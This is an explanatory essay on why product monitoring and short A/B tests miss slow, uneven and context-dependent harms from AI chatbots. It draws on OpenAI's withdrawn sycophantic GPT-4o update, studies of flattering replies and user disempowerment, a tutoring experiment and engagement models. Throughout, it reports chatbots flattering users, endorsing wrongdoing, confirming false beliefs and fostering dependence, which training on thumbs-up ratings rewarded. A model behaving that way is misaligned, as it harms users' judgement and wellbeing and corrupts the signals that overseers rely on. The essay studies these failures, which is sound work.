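# Why product monitoring and short tests miss the slow, uneven and context-dependent harms of AI

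## What are slow, uneven and context-dependent harms, and how are AI products checked for harm?

AI products such as chatbots, recommendation feeds and coding assistants can harm the people who use them, and the companies that make them check for harm before and after release. These checks work best when the harm is visible in a single output, such as instructions for a weapon or an invented drug dose. Other harm isn't visible in any single output. For example, a person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months of conversations, each of which would pass inspection. Much of the research on such effects concerns chatbots, partly because a chatbot interacts with the same person repeatedly and often stores what that person has told it.

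The Long Sprint's *The Second-Order Problem AI Governance Isn't Ready For, Yet*, an essay on product management, argues that such effects are hard to govern partly because they are longitudinal, probabilistic and contextual. The essay offers no data, but the three terms distinguish problems that people easily confuse.

### Three properties of harm

*Longitudinal harm* appears, or becomes serious, only after repeated use over weeks or months. A driver who follows satellite navigation for years, for example, may no longer be able to cross town without it, even though using it for one trip does no harm. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on chatbots, cites navigation systems as an older technology that can wear away a skill this way.

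*Probabilistic harm* is harm that a product makes more likely but doesn't cause in every user, so it shows up in rates and seldom in single cases. Suppose a chatbot starts to end every answer by suggesting another question, and the share of its users who sleep badly rises from 10 in 100 to 12 in 100. None of the twelve can tell whether they would have slept badly anyway. Real warning signs also come as rates. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is 1,500 people in every million, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made worse off.

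*Contextual harm* depends on the user's situation or history, so an output that is harmless to one person can damage another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked a chatbot how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer was to eat a bit less, step on the scales once or twice a week and measure your waist every two weeks, which is sound advice for most adults. The researchers also considered the same answer for a fictional 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. For her, regular weighing and measuring could set off a relapse, and the only line about disordered eating came after all the instructions.

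To see how general the problem was, the researchers put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model grade the answers for safety from 1 to 7. The grader scored the answers about 5 when it had no information about the user, but scored the same answers about 3 when it also received the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The direction of this difference is believable, but its exact size is less so, because no human experts validated the grades and the grading instructions themselves allowed a point off for highly vulnerable users. Adding five personal facts to each question made the answers safer for the most vulnerable users, but a gap of roughly one point remained, so developers can't rely on users to solve the problem by explaining their circumstances.

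An invented user, Ruth, shows how the three properties combine. She is 61 and has lived alone since her husband died. She asks a chatbot for recipes for one, and it answers warmly and asks how she is. By the second month she talks to it every evening. By the fourth she has stopped going to choir and answering her sister's calls, because the chatbot is easier company. She gives its replies a thumbs-up throughout. The harm is longitudinal because it builds up over many evenings. It is probabilistic because, of a thousand people who get the same warm replies, perhaps a handful withdraw as Ruth did, and some of those would have withdrawn without any chatbot. It is contextual because the offer to talk at any hour, which keeps Ruth at home, has no effect on a commuter who only wanted the recipe.

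### Risks at one moment and risks that accumulate

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish *synchronic* risks, which are visible at one point in time, from *diachronic* risks, which build up through continued use or come from changes in the user. In their example, a user brings up signs of poor mental health ten times. Ten mentions within one session, meaning one uninterrupted period of conversation, may mean the user is simply exploring the topic, while one mention in each of ten weekly sessions may point to a lasting and more dangerous state. The two cases contain about the same amount of text and differ only in timing, which a check confined to one session misses.

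They sort long-term effects into four groups:

- Socio-affective effects concern feelings and relationships: attachment to the chatbot, or a dependence on it that crowds out other people.
- Cognitive effects concern skill and judgement, as when someone who hands over every first draft loses the ability to write one, or trusts the system further than its accuracy warrants.
- Epistemic effects concern what a person believes and wants, from entrenched delusions to a slow drift in political views or life goals.
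- Clinical effects include new or worsening anxiety, depression and suicidal thinking, as well as compulsive use.

The groups overlap. For example, a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged for months is both a belief and a symptom. The scheme shows where to look for effects but doesn't estimate how often each one occurs. Ruth's case starts in the socio-affective group and could end in the clinical one.

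In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) divide harm by timescale into harm from a single reply, harm from many exchanges none of which is wrong alone, and long-term harm that alters a person's views, expectations and emotional judgement. They argue that long-term harm differs in kind as well as duration, and that the person may be unaware of it. If they are right, complaints and ratings will tend to miss it, since users can only report what they have noticed.

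### The checks that a model update meets

Developers keep changing the model behind a chatbot. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed each one. OpenAI published this account after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI has since added to its checks, and other developers may check their models differently.

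The review began with *offline evaluation*, a test of the model on prepared prompts without real users. OpenAI's test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. These tests examine the model's replies and stop when the reply or the prepared conversation ends. The scores help OpenAI decide whether a candidate model goes further in the review. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that model, reports that a sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The replies clearly improved, but the score doesn't measure how such replies affect a reader.

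OpenAI has since moved these tests closer to real use. For GPT-5.5, it estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample of de-identified user conversations that resembles live traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warned that such estimates reflect one point in time, because both the traffic and the company's methods change over time.

Next, employees talk to the model themselves. In what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers spend time with the candidate model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. They can notice oddities that nobody wrote a test for. But there are few testers, and they are assessing the model rather than talking to it every evening for company, as Ruth does. In spring 2025, OpenAI considered the testers' impressions in its launch decision, but they could not formally block the launch. OpenAI later promised to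 let such qualitative signals block a launch.

*Safety evaluations* already had that power. They asked mostly whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and they also tested its answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. OpenAI had tests for deception and for invented facts too, but used them more to follow progress than to hold back a release. For its most advanced models the company adds *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or about twelve hours each on average. Their priorities included the planning of violent attacks, biological weapons and ways around the model's safeguards. A red teamer usually plays an adversary, and Ruth is nobody's adversary. (Microsoft's red team, which also tested GPT-5, did include emotional dependency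 among its 18 areas of harm.)

Coverage has since widened. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Between the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. Both sets consist of deliberately hard cases, so the early scores do not represent typical conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. These tests improve on the 2025 process, but they still grade what the model writes. A score of 0.976 means that nearly all replies to difficult prompts stayed within policy, but it does not measure how many people come to rely on the chatbot.

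The *A/B test* is the first check to involve real users. It gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. OpenAI ran A/B tests on a small number of users once the safety checks were under way, and looked at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI did not state how long the tests ran. The results directly inform the decision to launch.

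The strength of the design is *random assignment*. Chance alone decides who gets which version, so the two groups start out alike on average in age, mood, loneliness and everything else, including things that the company never measured. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the new version is the likely cause. What the comparison estimates is the *average treatment effect*, the mean difference in an outcome between users given a change and users not given it. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome that user $i$ would have with the new version and $Y_i(0)$ for the same user's outcome with the old one. For $N$ users, then,

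$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr).$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at the same time, so the experimenter subtracts the old group's mean from the new group's mean. This difference doesn't show the effect on each person. An average rise of one point could mean that everyone rose by one point, or that one user in ten rose by ten points and the rest did not change.

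Companies also seldom wait to measure the outcome that matters most. They measure a *surrogate*, an earlier outcome that stands in for it. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and a chatbot company may use this week's ratings as a surrogate for whether the product benefits someone over a year. A surrogate works only if changes that improve it also improve the later outcome. It fails in Ruth's case, where the ratings are excellent but the year goes badly.

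An A/B test can examine replies as well as ratings. In early tests of GPT-5, OpenAI found from a random sample of live replies that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o. It gave no such figure for emotional dependency, which it said was hard to measure, partly because its prevalence appeared to be low.

After launch, the company turns to *dashboard metrics*, figures computed continuously from product logs. These can cover every user for as long as the product runs, and they inform decisions to keep, adjust or withdraw a version. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI spent two days reviewing early usage data and feedback before it began to reverse course. But the choice of figure matters more than the length of the record. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks, and says it pays attention to whether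 people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Ruth's daily visits would count as such a sign. OpenAI also says it is working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

*Safety classifiers*, automated systems that label a message or conversation as risky or not, run on live traffic at the same time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its tools for finding content that may break its rules, alongside human review. Each check is a quick judgement about a particular piece of content, used to decide whether to block it or look into it further. Since 2026 ChatGPT has also been able to use limited information from across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs, which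 the company keeps for a limited time and the model uses to shape its replies when a serious concern arises. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, none of which Ruth has mentioned.

Each property of harm breaks an assumption that several of the checks share:

| Property of harm | Assumption it breaks | Tests before launch (offline, hands-on, safety, red teaming) | A/B tests and dashboards | Safety classifiers |
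|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | Harm shows soon after exposure | Prepared conversations and test sessions end early | A short test can end before the effect appears; a return rate can rise with dependence | Most labels concern one message or conversation |
| Probabilistic | The typical case stands for all cases | Too few people take part for a rare reaction to appear | The mean dilutes harm to a small group | Each case looks ordinary; the excess shows only in rates |
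| Contextual | An output is safe or unsafe in itself | The grader seldom knows the user's circumstances | A thumbs-up counts the same from everyone | The text may not reveal the user's situation |

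## Why can a harmful change look like a success at first?

Users in tests liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Two accounts explain how this happened. OpenAI's post-mortem is the better source on the training and the dates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous, and covers the disagreement inside the company better.

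### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem began in *reinforcement learning*, which OpenAI uses to train a model further after it has learned from a large body of text and from example answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The new signal and several other changes, including one to the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened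 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of the update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem reports that the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It doesn't mention the name HH or the daily return rate.

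Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it, so the testers had only their impressions to set against favourable numbers. (Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.) OpenAI relied on the numbers and later described this as the wrong decision.

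The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

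OpenAI described that earlier version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. After public complaints, OpenAI therefore withdrew the version whose flattery was blatant enough to annoy people, but returned hundreds of millions of users to one with a milder form of the same fault.

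OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its launch review, try some versions on volunteers first and announce even subtle updates. It also promised better A/B tests but did not say which measurements it would add.

That last promise matters because the A/B test was a less independent check than it seems. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it also looked at thumbs-up ratings, among other figures, in A/B tests. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattering people will tend to do well in a test that counts approval.

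### How harm can raise a metric that normally tracks benefit

Companies watch return visits, ratings and task speed because these figures usually rise when a product improves, but they can also rise when it gets worse.

An early example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. During an experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi (2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Bing measured its progress by its share of searches and by revenue, so the broken version looked better by those measures. A bug is easy to reject once someone finds it, but if a deliberate redesign had produced the same numbers, they would have looked like a good reason to launch it.

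Bing responded by adding other measurements. *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a combined criterion that weighs revenue against the user's experience, including the number of sessions per user. This makes sense for a search engine, because someone who gets bad results has to type more queries today but has less reason to come back next week. But HH's users also came back more often. A search engine has few ways to bring people back other than being useful, while a chatbot can also do it by offering company and praise.

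*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical account of how people can engage with something without benefiting from it. It starts with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. People often do things in the moment that they don't want to do on reflection, and a host who looks only at what guests eat will miss this. If the bowl held salad, the host would probably be right to conclude that the guest wanted more.

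In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as what the person really wants. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Three numbers describe the content:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
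- $p$ is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. The paper calls this "moreishness".

Each item also costs the user $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar{v}-W$. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on, for $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these is a pure loss of $W$. As long as the user visits at all, the average session length $T$ and the average net benefit $S$ are therefore

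$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Moreishness adds to the first expression and subtracts from the second. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$. If the expected benefit falls below zero, the reflective self stops opening the app, so session length drops to zero.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let $\bar{v}=2$ and $W=1$.

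| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Average session (items) | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| The most moreish content that users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The changes in the second and third rows both lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8, so they would look equally successful in an A/B test that records session length. Yet one raises the user's benefit by 60% and the other cuts it by 60%. The fourth row illustrates Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If moreishness increases slightly beyond that point, the user goes "cold turkey" and quits. The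 company would see steady growth followed by a sudden loss, with no warning in the session data.

The problem can arise even when a company isn't greedy. The platform in the model is designed only to make its users happy, but it fails because it infers what people want from what they do. Rising engagement can still be a good sign, because where moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The model shows how the problem could arise, but not how common it is.

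*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) also finds, using a theoretical model of recommendation systems, that maximising engagement can greatly reduce the benefit to users. Its result is more hopeful in one respect, because a system that mixes some risky but potentially very rewarding items with popular ones can come close to the best achievable levels of both engagement and user benefit, without measuring benefit. If that holds in practice, companies could avoid much of the harm without giving up much engagement.

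### High ratings for harmful conversations

People usually rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences, so ratings can mislead just as session length can, even though someone who clicks thumbs-up has stopped to judge the answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattering advice affects people and how much they like it. They first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

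Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed, with the analysis fixed in advance. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them.

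The sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live conversations. They also made people less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet participants rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again in the live conversations and in one of the imagined-dispute experiments. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

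This was in effect an A/B test with a few extra questions at the end, and those questions revealed the harm. A company that ran the same experiment but recorded only quality, trust and intention to return would have launched the sycophantic version. One of the experiments also varied the style of the reply, from warm and human to neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Some of OpenAI's testers had been worried about tone, but a developer who made a model like HH sound less warm, while leaving it just as ready to agree, might remove the annoyance without reducing the harm.

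These results have limits. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval but not with a neutral reply, so part of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. In the live conversations, the researchers heard only one side of each story, so they could not tell which participants had been in the right and were therefore not harmed by becoming more confident. After a single conversation, participants said they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than several weeks of actual behaviour would be.

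The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't truly their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. In one typical pattern, Claude wrote someone's romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The researchers called the potential *actualised* when the conversation showed signs that the harm had happened, for example when a user came back after sending such a message and wrote "it wasn't me".

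Software read the conversations to protect privacy. One Claude model filtered out those where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the potential for it in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, though that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, reports severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The figures for value judgements and actions were about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

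Sharma and colleagues also studied a second set of more than 500,000 conversations, all of which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. When the harm had apparently happened, approval was well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but still above average if they had come to believe something false.

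The drop in approval is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret rarely click thumbs-up. The exception for false beliefs is more informative. In the December conversations, some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs, so they had no complaint to make. A company that relies on ratings will therefore miss the mistakes that users don't recognise, and will hear about the others only if users come back to rate the conversation.

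These are correlations in a self-selected sample. Only some users rate conversations, they rate the whole conversation rather than a particular reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly address these limitations, because in them the sycophancy itself caused the higher ratings.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden step. A shift towards personal topics explains some of the rise, though the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The people who leave ratings may have changed too. If better models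 make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but not yet evidence that Claude became more harmful.

Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which of several answers people would prefer and so supplies a reward during training. This may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it, so it did not share the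 apparent bias of users' ratings, but it did not correct the problem either. This result is only a rough guide because the prompts were artificial and the automated grading was noisy.

Sharma and colleagues take seriously the possibility that users approve of these conversations because they want someone else to decide, and are entitled to want that. Patients defer to doctors, and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority, without harm. Someone who is too tired to write an awkward email and gladly sends the chatbot's draft may have lost nothing. This is a good reason not to treat the rate of disempowerment *potential* as a rate of harm. But this explanation fits false beliefs much less well. A man who asks whether his colleagues are spying on him wants to know the truth, not to delegate a decision. A confident but false "yes" fails him by his own standard, even if he rates it highly.

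### Better practice, worse exams

Performance measures look more objective than ratings because they record what a person achieved rather than how they felt about it, but the person may have achieved it with the tool's help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

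| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Base harmed students' learning, but the practice grades alone made both tools look successful. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students relied on GPT Base so heavily that they copied even its flawed answers without understanding the material. Asking students how much they had learned would not have helped much, because Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI overestimated their learning.

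The size of the improvement did not predict the damage either. GPT Tutor raised practice grades far more than GPT Base and did little or no harm to exam grades, so a rule of thumb such as "be suspicious of large gains" does not work. As with the two kinds of content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the metric rose in both cases, and a separate measurement was needed to distinguish them.

The separate measurement here was an exam taken without the tool. Product teams rarely have such a measurement, because their logs cover people only while they are using the product. For instance, a coding assistant's dashboard can show how quickly programmers finish tasks with the assistant, but not whether they could still find a bug without it.

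How much losing a skill matters depends on what the task is for. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't obviously worse off. The same may be true of an accountant who forgets long division. But a student who completes a worksheet without learning from it is worse off, because learning is the worksheet's only purpose. Bastani and colleagues add that people need skills of their own to check an AI's answers. That argument weakens somewhat as models make fewer mistakes, but students would still need practice to learn.

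### Do return visits show that a product is useful?

OpenAI defends return visits on the grounds that people come back to things that help them. In its August 2025 statement of aims, the company wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the sycophantic update.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives the defence some theoretical support. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects to gain. The impulsive self can only prolong the visit. A return visit is therefore better evidence of benefit than a long session.

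A return visit is still weak evidence that an update has made things better. In the invented example above, a user whose benefit is 8 comes back, and so does a user whose benefit has fallen to 2. The visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The model also assumes that people can accurately estimate what they will gain from a visit, and it leaves out how past use can change what someone needs later, an effect central to economic models of addiction.

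At first, Ruth's alternatives to an evening with her chatbot were choir practice and a call from her sister, but now the alternative is an empty house. In the model's terms, $W$ has fallen, and the net benefit of each visit, $\bar{v}-W$, has risen. Opening the app makes more sense every month, even though her life is getting worse. No amount of data on her visits would reveal this, because the loss is in what she has stopped doing elsewhere.

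Return visits become an even riskier measure when companies use them to choose between versions. Suppose a company launches an update only if the return rate in its A/B test holds steady or rises. Some updates will make the chatbot more useful, while others will make it more flattering, quicker to suggest another question, or slower to admit that it doesn't know. Any of these changes may bring people back, and the company will keep those that do. Over many updates, the product drifts towards whatever retains users, even if nobody intends it.

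This pressure is probably not very strong so far. Choosing one version out of four provides only two bits of information, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Training on ratings is far more powerful because it adjusts the model in response to a great many judgements. In April 2025 the training most likely produced the flattery, and the A/B test then failed to stop it. The pressure would grow if companies tested many more small changes, or tuned chatbots separately for different groups of users.

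Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about how companies train models, rejects the idea that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot. His *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) blames an error in training and evaluation, and reports that leading people who shape model behaviour at AI companies don't think about user retention at all. He may well be right about them, but a rule for deciding which model to launch can favour flattery even if nobody training the model intends it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Lambert also suggests that the withdrawn model may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test result may have been correct for the average user.

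The same metrics can make a repair look like a failure. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Four employees said that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

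OpenAI finally scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By its figures, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people. Some of them begged Altman to keep the model, and others tried to rebuild it on their own computers. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. The people it helped and the people who would grieve for it would all have appeared in OpenAI's logs as loyal daily users.

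## Why do short A/B tests miss effects that build up over months, and do longer ones catch them?

Return visits can mislead a company because they don't measure benefit, but even a good measure misleads if the company reads it too early. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-run effects. A typical experiment on these platforms lasts between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

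### How a two-week test can approve a harmful change

Suppose a chatbot update gives each user a constant benefit of 2 units a week, perhaps in time saved. It also has a cost that starts at zero and grows by 0.25 units each week, perhaps because the user is slowly losing a skill. The net weekly effect after $t$ weeks, and the average effect over a test of $T$ weeks, are

$$e(t) = 2 - 0.25t, \qquad \bar{e}(T) = 2 - 0.125T.$$

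A two-week test measures an average gain of 1.75 units a week, so the company launches the update. The net weekly effect falls to zero at week 8, and the update does harm every week after that. The running total stays positive until week 16, when the accumulated losses cancel the early gains. Over a full year, the average effect is -4.5 units a week.

How the analyst summarises the data therefore matters. A 12-week test, which is longer than most, still shows an average gain of 0.5, although by its last day the update is leaving each user 1 unit a week worse off. An analyst who plots each week separately will see the problem two months before one who looks only at the running average.

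A very large two-week test might detect that the weekly effect had fallen from 2 to 1.5, but it could not show where the fall would end. Real costs often level off. If the cost approaches a ceiling $C$ along the curve $C(1-e^{-t/(4C)})$, it starts at the same rate of 0.25 a week and then slows:

| Path of the cost | Average effect in a two-week test | Weekly effect after a year | Average over the year |
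|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 1.75 | -11 | -4.5 |
| Levels off at 4 | 1.76 | -1.8 | -0.8 |
| Levels off at 1.5 | 1.78 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Only one of these three updates is worth launching. To tell them apart after two weeks, the company would have to distinguish 1.75 from 1.78 and know the shape of the curve in advance.

### What companies found when they waited

Pandora, a music streaming service, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months, which is unusually long for such a test (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The heaviest schedule produced 84% more adverts per hour than the lightest. At first, each 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and by the end of the test it was 0.07%. A test of a month or two would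 have shown that more advertising reduces listening, but would have measured only about a third of the eventual effect.

How long a test needs to run also depends on the outcome it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on a second Pandora experiment, which ran for 18 months with more than seven million users. The effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months.

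*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people learn to ignore adverts next to search results, which it calls "ads blindness". To measure this, the researchers usually exposed users to a change for about three months. People became less willing to click on any advert after seeing poor ones, and more willing after seeing good ones. Short tests had made extra adverts appear to raise revenue, because the tests ended before users had learned to ignore the adverts. Google then cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

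In some experiments the effect changed direction. Facebook tested sending people only the notifications relevant to them. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year the people who received fewer notifications were spending more time there than the control group. Sigerson and colleagues collected this case and the others in the table, except for Pandora's figures.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
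|---|---|---|
| Pandora: 1% more advertising | Listening down 0.02% | Down 0.07% after 21 months |
| Facebook: fewer notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook: fewer quality rules in the feed, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| YouTube: "trashy" or tabloid-style videos ranked lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
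| Pinterest: badges added | Daily active users up 7% | Still up, but by 2.5% |

These cases are probably not typical. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign and that published work exaggerates how often they do, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose effect was statistically significant in one direction and later significant in the other, but found none. A company that runs thousands of tests a year on button colours and page layouts can reasonably expect a short test to show the correct direction of an effect.

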